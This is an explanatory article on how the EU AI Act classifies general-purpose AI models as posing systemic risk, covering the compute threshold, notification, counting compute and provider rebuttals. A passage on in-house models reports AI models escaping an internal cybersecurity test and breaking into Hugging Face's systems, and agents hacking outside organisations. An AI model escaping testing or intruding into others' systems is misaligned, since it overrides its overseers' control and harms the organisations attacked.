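# How AI models are notified or designated under systemic-risk rules

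## What does it mean for an AI model to fall under systemic-risk rules?

Systemic-risk rules are legal duties that apply only to the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union has such rules in its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the Act, a company whose model falls into this class must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. A company whose model falls outside the class has far fewer duties. The developer first decides whether its own model belongs in the class, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also make its own decision.

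Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and sorts them by use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, is "high-risk" because of that use. A model is only a component, and needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Sorting by use makes little sense for a component that may end up in thousands of different products, and Chapter V of the Act, which covers models, sorts mainly by capability instead. People often confuse "high-risk", which applies to systems, with "systemic risk", which applies to models. The two sets of rules also follow different timetables.

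### Three definitions

Point 63 of *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition covers models however they are released, whether behind a paid interface or available for anyone to download. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It sets no numerical threshold, but under non-binding guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (a unit explained below) and it can generate language, images or video.

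Under the Act, the responsible company is the "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers in third countries on the same terms as European ones.

Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative, so a model that led the field one year can be well behind it two years later without changing. The European Commission notes in its questions and answers on the Act that the set of systemic-risk models may change as the state of the art advances and as society adapts to more capable models. The definition names no benchmark and doesn't specify how close to the leading models a model must come.

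Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and meets two further conditions. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the many products that other firms build on it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples: a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, an autonomous model that people fail to keep under control, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

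The AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from finance, where it means the risk that a whole system breaks down, typically because one failure sets off others. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object that the Act leaves out interaction and considers only the properties of single models. They also see no reason why manipulation, discrimination or false output at scale should count as systemic only when a frontier model is the source, since widely used older models can do the same damage. They have a strong case on the wording of point 65. The Commission concedes in its own questions and answers that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, such as through their reach or through scaffolding (the extra software that lets a model use tools and act in several steps). The Commission can bring such models under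 the rules by designating those whose capabilities *or impact* are equivalent to those of the leading models. It is less clear how far that power extends, because the Act's definition of systemic risk is tied to the most advanced models.

### The compute threshold

No one can tell from a model's specifications whether it has "high-impact capabilities", especially before training is over, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are simple arithmetic steps on numbers with decimal points. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

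The threshold of 10^25 operations is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A processor performing a million billion operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach it, and ten thousand of them working together would take about twelve days. The threshold is a hundred times higher than the 10^23 figure that the Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model, so models across a wide range of training compute are general-purpose but carry no presumption of systemic risk. Article 51 refers to the cumulative compute used for training but does not itself list which operations count towards it.

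A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission does not need to run benchmarks to show that the model is among the most capable, and the provider has to argue that it is a special case. Below the threshold there is no presumption either way. A model trained with less compute still belongs in the class if an evaluation with suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks, shows high-impact capabilities. The 10^25 threshold is therefore not the definition of a systemic-risk model, although it is commonly used as shorthand for one.

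Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles), in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues doubt that the compute threshold still meets this standard. Developers have learned to get more capability out of each unit of compute, and advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, have further weakened the link between the size of the training run and the model's capabilities. Hacker and colleagues expect the threshold to miss smaller models embedded deep in critical infrastructure and to include compute-intensive models that hardly anyone relies on.

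The drafters foresaw at least part of this. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a binding measure that changes specified parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the 10^25 figure.

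### What classification costs a provider

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some baseline duties. Under *Article 53* in the European Commission's edition, it must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Classification adds four more duties, which stand in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

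- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
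- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

A provider does not need the Commission's permission before it releases a systemic-risk model, but it must be able to show that it meets the duties. It can do so by following a code of practice, a voluntary document that translates the duties into concrete steps. A provider that does not follow a code must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

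Systemic-risk status affects open-source providers more than others because it ends two exemptions. Normally, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers that training produces), architecture and usage information public, is exempt from the two documentation duties in Article 53. If it is based outside the EU, it is also exempt from the duty in Article 54 to appoint a representative there. Open-source providers must produce the copyright policy and the training summary whether or not the model counts as a systemic-risk model.

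According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systemic-risk models also do not qualify for an exemption for internal use. Under the recital, the duties for models should not apply to other models that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

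### Who decides, and by which routes

The Commission is the sole enforcer for general-purpose AI models. A recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, describes the Commission's competence over these models as exclusive. The AI Office does the work, but it is part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity, so any mention of the AI Office in the Act means the Commission.

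Two other bodies advise. The European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each member state, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when judging, for example, whether a code of practice is adequate. The Commission also selects independent experts for the scientific panel, which can formally warn the AI Office about a particular model by issuing a qualified alert.

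A model can enter the class by three routes, all of them in *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition:

- Notification: the provider reports to the Commission, within two weeks at the latest, that its model has high-impact capabilities or is going to have them.
- Designation of an unnotified model: the Commission learns of a model that presents systemic risks, finds that no one has notified it, and declares it a systemic-risk model.
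- Designation on the Annex XIII criteria: the Commission, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, designates a model on the strength of a list of factors that includes its size, its capabilities and its number of users.

The routes differ in their legal basis and in what the provider can do afterwards, but they lead to the same duties and publicity. The Commission must ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and must keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information.

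### When the rules apply

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce it began only on 2 August 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) also notes this one-year gap. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe that year as a period of informal collaboration with the AI Office's technical staff, but make clear that providers of the most advanced models already had a legal duty to notify. The Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines.

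Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring a model into compliance if they placed it on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Models released since then have no such grace period.

The Digital Omnibus did not change this calendar. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records its publication on 24 July 2026, with entry into force three days later. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the rules for models. The amending text makes no changes between Articles 50 and 56 or to Annex XIII, and the Commission's consolidated versions of Articles 51 and 52 show no amendments. The changes to nearby provisions are modest. The Commission no longer needs a formal implementing act to approve a code of practice, member states that call on the scientific panel may have to pay its experts at the Commission's rates, and the AI Office is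 to receive "adequate resources" for enforcement, without prejudice to the EU's budgetary procedure.

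## How does a developer notify the Commission of its own model?

A company may have to notify the Commission of a large AI model before training begins. Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, the provider must notify "without delay and in any event within two weeks" once its model meets the condition for classification, or once "it becomes known that it will be met". The reason for this early deadline, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing resources in advance, so a provider can know that its model will pass the threshold well before the model is finished.

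### The estimate and the deadline

Section 2.3.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out the practical steps. The provider estimates the total compute it will use before starting the large pre-training run, the main run in which a model acquires its general capabilities from a huge body of data. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. If it is lower, the provider must closely monitor its actual and expected compute, during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to.

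The Act's phrase "becomes known" suggests near certainty, but in the Commission's view a notification may be due as soon as the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. A company unsure whether its planned model will meet the requirement would do well to notify early, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

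The Commission expected the first notifications within two weeks of 2 August 2025, from every provider that had trained a systemic-risk model for later release, or was training or planning one. The Commission does not appear to have revised the Guidelines since then. Its summer 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, still refers providers to them.

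It is less clear whether a model below the compute threshold can trigger the duty. Article 52(1) refers to the condition of high-impact capabilities, which a model can have with less compute, and the Commission's summary of the article mentions both the threshold and the capabilities. Under a narrower footnote in the Guidelines, until the Commission adopts a delegated act with further benchmarks, the duty arises only when a model passes the compute threshold or when a provider heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The wording of the Act favours the broader reading, but a provider that relied on the footnote would have a good defence if the Commission tried to fine it.

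### What the provider sends

The notification can be short, but it must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement for classification as a model with systemic risk. For the compute threshold, the European Commission wants the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and an explanation of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information. Benchmark results and details of the model's design matter mainly if the provider also argues, in the same notification, that its model should exceptionally not be classified as posing systemic risk.

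The European Commission says providers must submit the notification through EU SEND, a platform that keeps documents confidential and verifies their authenticity. A provider based outside the EU can have its authorised representative submit it. The extra duties start when the model meets the condition, whether or not the Commission has replied. A provider that fails to notify still has those duties, and it risks a fine and the designation of its model.

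### Which operations count

The Act gives only a rough idea of what belongs in the estimate. One recital mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of activities that improve a model before deployment. In the annex to the Guidelines, the European Commission adds a general rule that providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too quickly, but it gives examples of what to include and what to leave out.

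| Use of compute | Does it count? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | They update the model's parameters directly |
| Generating synthetic data that the public cannot access | Yes, including discarded samples | The provider needed all the samples to select the good ones |
| Training existing weights that the provider merges or builds on | Yes | None given |
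| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No | It may be impossible to tell apart from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | Only people learn from them |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None given |
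| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | None given |

A provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model), including samples it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

The rule on distillation is much more lenient. In distillation, a model learns to imitate another, usually larger, "parent" model. The provider counts the compute used to train the new model but not the compute that went into the parent. A small model can therefore acquire much of a leading model's ability while its official total stays far below 10^25.

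The list of what counts toward the threshold does not name reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many trial answers and learns from how they score. The general rule seems to cover the trial answers, since producing them is part of how the model improves, and the rule on discarded samples supports this reading. Training the separate reward model that scores the answers does not count. The annex leaves open whether *running* that reward model counts, which could matter to a company that does a lot of reinforcement learning and is close to the threshold.

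### A worked example

Providers may use any method of estimation, as long as they believe the result to be accurate within 30 percent. The European Commission describes two. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed that they actually reach. The architecture method counts the operations that the model's design requires, and for some large language models it comes down to a short formula:

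C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (fragments of text). The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose that a company plans a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and wants to train it on 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training then takes:

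6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10 percent below the threshold, so a company that stopped counting here would not notify. But suppose it also needs 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training). That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the company must notify. If it planned the post-training from the start, it knew the total before pre-training began, and the two weeks run from then. If it decided on the extra training later, they run from that decision.

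The hardware method should give a similar answer. One of the Commission's examples assumes a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second that averages half that speed. Ten thousand such chips would take about 26 days to perform 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

The 30 percent margin is wide compared with the company's distance from the threshold. If its estimate is 1.1 × 10^25, the true total could be anywhere between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. If its estimate is 9.0 × 10^24, the true total could be almost 1.2 × 10^25. Under the Guidelines, a provider just below the threshold does not have to notify as a precaution. It has to document its assumptions and uncertainties and keep monitoring, so a company that would rather stay below the threshold has some room to keep its estimate there.

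The short formula can also overstate the compute used to train a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission gives the formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, and defines P as the total number of parameters. Mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now build, use only some of their parameters for each token. If the company's model had a trillion parameters and used 100 billion for each token, the formula would give 9.0 × 10^25 with the total number and 9.0 × 10^24 with the active number. The second figure is closer to the computation the chips perform. The provider of such a model should rely on the annex's more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations performed in each.

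### Why later versions count as the same model

Developers usually make several versions of a model by training it further after release, compressing it, or specialising it for tasks such as programming. In Section 2.2 of the Guidelines, the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, whether before or after release. It does so because techniques such as distillation and the merging of weights make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

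Compute therefore adds up across versions. If the company in the example had released its model at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP without notifying the Commission, later updates using more than 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total would push the model over the threshold. A provider could object that the recital on cumulative compute refers only to improvements "prior to deployment". The Commission evidently disagrees, since it tells providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

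Under the single-model rule, the transitional period also covers later versions of a model. The Guidelines apply the August 2027 deadline to the whole lifecycle of models released before 2 August 2025. A version from 2026 can therefore have the same deadline if it comes from the same pre-training run as a model released in the EU before the cut-off date.

Outsiders often cannot tell which versions of a model share a pre-training run. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* checks the summaries of training content that all providers must publish. The Lab found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not tell whether this was a breach. If Luna is the base for Sol, one summary may be enough. The Lab adds that Sol would need its own summary if it were different enough to be a separate model, but the Guidelines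 apply such a test only when *another* company modifies the model.

### When another company modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model does not normally become a provider. The European Commission treats it as one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The model in the example was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Under this test, a downstream company that uses more than that becomes the provider of the modified version. Because the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities, and the downstream company must send its own notification.

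If the company doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the threshold itself, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It can also be unclear who modified the model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online interface, the weights may never leave the provider, and the Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the modification.

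The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. It chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of additional data takes more compute. A fixed limit would catch modest changes to very large models and miss drastic changes to small ones.

The section on modified models does not cover an original model that was just below the threshold. Suppose the company in the example had skipped post-training and stopped at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company then added 4.0 × 10^24. This is more than a third of the original model's compute, so the second company becomes a provider, but the original was never presumed to be a systemic-risk model. But the annex requires providers to include the compute used to produce any existing weights they build on. That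 would seem to put the modified model at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and require the second company to notify the Commission.

### Models that stay in-house or outside the EU

The early deadline fits awkwardly with the Act's definitions. A developer may have to notify the Commission before it has a model to place on the market, but the definitions cover only companies that place a model on the EU market, and they exclude research models before their release.

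The Commission ties the duty to notify to the developer's plans for the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies the duty to models "to be placed on the EU market", and the Guidelines refer to training with a view to release there. On this reading, a developer that trains a model above the threshold but plans to use it only as an experiment, or to sell it only outside the EU, does not have to notify the Commission. If it later decides to release the model in the EU, the two-week notification period presumably starts with that decision.

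A model can count as being on the EU market even if its developer sells it only elsewhere. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to an American software company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market and the developer to be its provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU, for instance in its contract. The software company then becomes the provider.

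The Commission considers that purely internal use can also count as placing a model on the market, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that sorts a company's own job applicants in Europe would probably qualify. A model that an AI company uses only to help develop its next model is harder to classify. The company could call this research, and a regulator could answer that the company's commercial models depend on it.

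Whether the Act covers models kept in-house became an urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident", and warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), is more pessimistic about the law. It describes a structural gap, because the duties depend on a model being placed on the market and the models that escaped were still in internal testing.

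The single-model rule could close part of this gap. If OpenAI's research model came from the same pre-training run as a model that it sells in the EU, the Guidelines would treat the two as one model, and the duties would cover both. If the research model had its own pre-training run, whether the duties applied would depend on what OpenAI used it for. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The Commission may soon have to decide whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that this question is open and that the EU is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations.

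### What is public about notifications

Very little is public about the notifications. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* mentions that the AI Office has "received information" from providers since August 2025 and has held technical compliance dialogues with them. It gives no number or names and does not separate notifications from other information. There appears to be no public count of notifications. The Act sets no date for publishing the official list of systemic-risk models, and the list does not seem to have appeared yet. No provider seems to have confirmed publicly that it notified the Commission of a particular model, although such a statement would be easy to miss in a company's legal documents.

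The signatures under the code of practice are public, but they do not show which companies have notified the Commission. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta has not signed. A provider can sign up to the commitments on systemic risk without having a systemic-risk model, and a company that refuses to sign must still notify.

The number of notifications should be growing, since the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. It is unclear whether all their providers have notified the Commission. A month earlier, in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) quoted an official who found some smaller providers forthcoming but larger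 ones hesitant to share information. The official was complaining about compliance in general, including the summaries of training content, so the complaint does not show that any provider failed to notify.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the Commission has not publicly identified the companies that received its questions on safety and security. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have a working list of these providers, drawn up from notifications or its own research.

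## Can a developer argue that a notified model should not be classified?

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can also argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. Article 52(2) of the AI Act allows it to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no such risk. If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject them, and the model stays in the systemic-risk class. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

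### Two different arguments

A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption suggests, or that the model is as capable as the leading ones but presents no systemic risk. The wording of Article 52(2) fits only the second argument, because it refers to a model that, "although it meets that requirement" of having high-impact capabilities, presents no systemic risk.

The European Commission nevertheless accepts both arguments in its Guidelines. It reasons that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model that lacks those capabilities cannot present systemic risk. This generous reading must be right, because a presumption that nobody could contest would be a definition. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's note for clients, also treats both arguments as open to providers.

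### What the provider has to prove

The provider bears the burden of producing evidence. When a provider disputes its model's capabilities, the Commission asks whether the provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It applies a similar test when large online platforms contest their status under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

How demanding this test is remains unclear. Calling a presumption into question takes less than disproving it, but "manifestly" suggests that the doubt must be plain and that close cases go against the provider. A model that trails the leaders by a wide margin on nearly every benchmark should pass, but one that trails them in mathematics and matches them in programming probably would not. The Guidelines contain no separate test for the argument about risk, so a provider making that argument presumably has to meet the stricter wording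 of Article 52(3) and "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk.

The Commission expects whatever the provider knows, at the time of notification, about the capabilities that the model has or will have, including benchmark results. Since training may not have started, these results can be forecasts. One way to produce them is a scaling analysis, in which the developer trains a series of smaller models, measures how their scores rise with compute, and extends the curve to the planned size. The Commission also strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capabilities, such as:

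- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the types of input and output, such as text or images;
- the tools that the provider expects the model to use;
- the expected context length, meaning how much material the model can take into account at once.

The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. The company in the earlier example estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, only 10 percent above it. Suppose that the leading developers had already trained models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 27 times as much, and that a scaling analysis put the company's model well below theirs on a broad set of benchmarks. The company would then have a strong case, though a much weaker one if it had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

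Providers cannot know in advance which benchmarks will persuade the Commission or how large a gap will be enough. The Commission could settle this by delegated act but does not seem to have done so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a press report on an internal note, the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and de-prioritised work on systemic-risk criteria. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) coordinated a pool of experts who developed methods for judging when a model might pose systemic risks. Their work informed the Guidelines, but the Guidelines' paragraphs on rebuttals name no benchmark.

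### Why safety measures do not count

The Commission does not accept that a highly capable model presents no systemic risk because of its safeguards, whether these are already in place or only planned. Such safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and restricting who can use it. The Commission considers that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can count the same safeguards towards its duties under Article 55.

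A provider can contest the classification only if the model would present no systemic risk even without its safety and security measures. In its questions and answers, the European Commission describes the risk that remains after those measures as "acceptable" systemic risk, which is still systemic risk. If a model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, the provider would presumably have to test a version without that training.

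The Commission's position makes sense, because a provider exempted because of its safeguards would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to test them, maintain them or protect the model against theft. Safeguards can also fail, since users find ways around refusals and anyone who obtains a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

It is not always clear what counts as a safeguard. Suppose a developer removes virology texts from its training data so that the model never learns how to make a virus more dangerous. This is a safety measure, but it also means the model lacks the capability, and the Commission lists data curation among the evidence on capabilities. The developer should have a stronger argument against classification if the model never acquired a capability than if a filter blocks it. The developer would still have to address the model's other capabilities, since a model that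 knows no virology may be among the best at hacking.

A provider that cannot cite its safeguards has little basis for arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk. It could claim that the model will not spread through the value chain because only a few customers will have access. But it could lift that limit at any time, and the Commission might well treat restricted access as another safeguard.

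A more promising argument depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. The narrowest would cover only types of harm unique to the most advanced models, which would exclude cyberattacks and disinformation because older models can help with both. The broadest would cover harm from any capability that the most advanced models have, even one as ordinary as producing text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad reading but conclude that the law supports one in between, under which a risk is systemic if its combined probability and severity are significantly higher in the most advanced models. On that reading, a provider could argue that its model adds little to the danger that older models already pose. The Commission could not dismiss this as a claim about safeguards, because it concerns the model itself.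 But a provider whose model was as capable as the most advanced ones would find it hard to show this for every type of harm.

### Does classification require proof of systemic risk?

Hacker and colleagues argue from the purpose and structure of the Act that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present systemic risk, as Article 3 defines it, to be classified. They concede that Article 51 seems at first to make the capabilities sufficient. But on that reading, they say, any model among the most advanced would be classified, even one whose "near-perfect guardrails" kept it from presenting such a risk.

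Other readers treat high-impact capabilities as enough for classification. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) says a model that crosses the compute threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities "and thus pose systemic risk". The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, quotes a recital under which a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". A recital cannot override an article, but it is good evidence of what the legislators meant.

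Article 52(2) seems to settle most of this dispute. It leaves the provider to show that a model with high-impact capabilities exceptionally presents no systemic risk, which would be pointless if the Commission already had to prove that risk under Article 51. Hacker and colleagues are right that a model without systemic risk should not be in the class, but they are probably wrong if they mean that someone must prove the risk before the model enters it. Their guardrails example also fits the Act poorly, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks, so we should expect models in the class to have guardrails.

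### What happens while the Commission decides, and afterwards

The provider must comply with the extra duties while the Commission considers its rebuttal. The Commission must give reasons for accepting or rejecting the rebuttal, and before rejecting it, must let the provider respond to a draft decision.

A rejection confirms that the model belongs in the class. An acceptance ends the extra duties, but only once the Commission informs the provider. If a provider ignored the duties for six months and then won, the Commission could still regard those six months as a breach. The provider could reasonably object that the duties never applied because its model never had high-impact capabilities, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk.

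The Commission's acceptance of a provider's argument is also provisional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. Because the Commission treats later versions from the same pre-training run as the same model, a major upgrade could bring the model back into the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also still designate the model under the Annex XIII criteria.

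Many rebuttals will concern models that do not exist yet, so the Commission's decision may take account of uncertainty in the provider's information and set conditions for a later reassessment. For example, the Commission could accept a forecast on condition that the provider reports the actual benchmark results after training.

### Can a provider leave the class by waiting?

The Commission expects the level of capabilities that counts as high-impact to rise as models improve, so a provider might hope to get its model out of the systemic-risk class just by waiting for competitors to release more capable ones.

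The date of the comparison makes this argument difficult. The Commission assesses whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", which is usually before pre-training begins. Suppose a company notifies in January, when the best models score 70 on a benchmark, and forecasts the same score for its own model. By the time it releases the model in December, the best models score 90. The rebuttal would probably still fail, because the forecast matched the best models at the time of notification. This rule disadvantages developers whose models take a long time to train, since competitors have longer to improve between notification and release.

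If the company waited until December to notify, the comparison would look better, but the company would have missed the two-week deadline by many months, which breaks the law. The extra duties would have applied all along, and the Commission would have good reason to make the comparison as of January, when the notification was due.

The company could instead notify on time and send more evidence later. Article 52(2) requires the arguments to come with the notification, but the Commission may consider new information once it becomes available. The decision has no deadline, so the December results might still arrive in time. However, the Commission has not explained whether it would compare them with the leaders in January or in December. Even if the rebuttal succeeded then, the company would already have done its safety testing for the release.

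If the Commission rejects a provider's arguments against classifying a notified model, the provider cannot request reassessment under Article 52(5). That provision applies to models that the Commission designated on the Annex XIII criteria, and does not cover models that entered the class through notification. Providers of notified models depend on whatever conditions for reassessment the Commission included in its decision.

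Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem" in which older models lose their classification when newer ones appear, even though the older models' risks and uses have not changed. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it overstates what happens to models above the compute threshold. A model's cumulative training compute never falls, so the presumption stays in place until the Commission accepts a rebuttal or raises the threshold. Hacker and colleagues also point out that when progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. If a dozen models have similar scores, a provider's case may depend on how close a model must come to "match" the leaders, which the Act does not specify.

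A company that waits to train a model just above 10^25 FLOP until several years after the leaders passed that level has a good argument against classification from the start. Its model will be well behind the frontier when released, so this is hardly a loophole.

A provider could also wait for the Commission to raise the threshold, which would end the presumption for models below the new figure. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, although the Act already has one. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported that experts who had helped draft the code of practice also called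 for a higher threshold. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change.

### Rebuttals so far

No provider appears to have said publicly that it has submitted a rebuttal, and the Commission does not appear to have published a decision on one. Mondaq's account of the Commission's first requests for information mentions no rebuttals. More providers may want to submit them as training runs grow. Quinn Emanuel note that a large number of models much smaller than the best-known ones have passed the threshold or may do so, and that their providers face significantly higher compliance costs as a result.

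Outsiders might not notice a successful rebuttal, because the Act does not require a list of models whose rebuttals the Commission has accepted. Such a model would be missing from the official list of systemic-risk models, just like a model that its provider had never notified.

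## When can the Commission designate a model itself?

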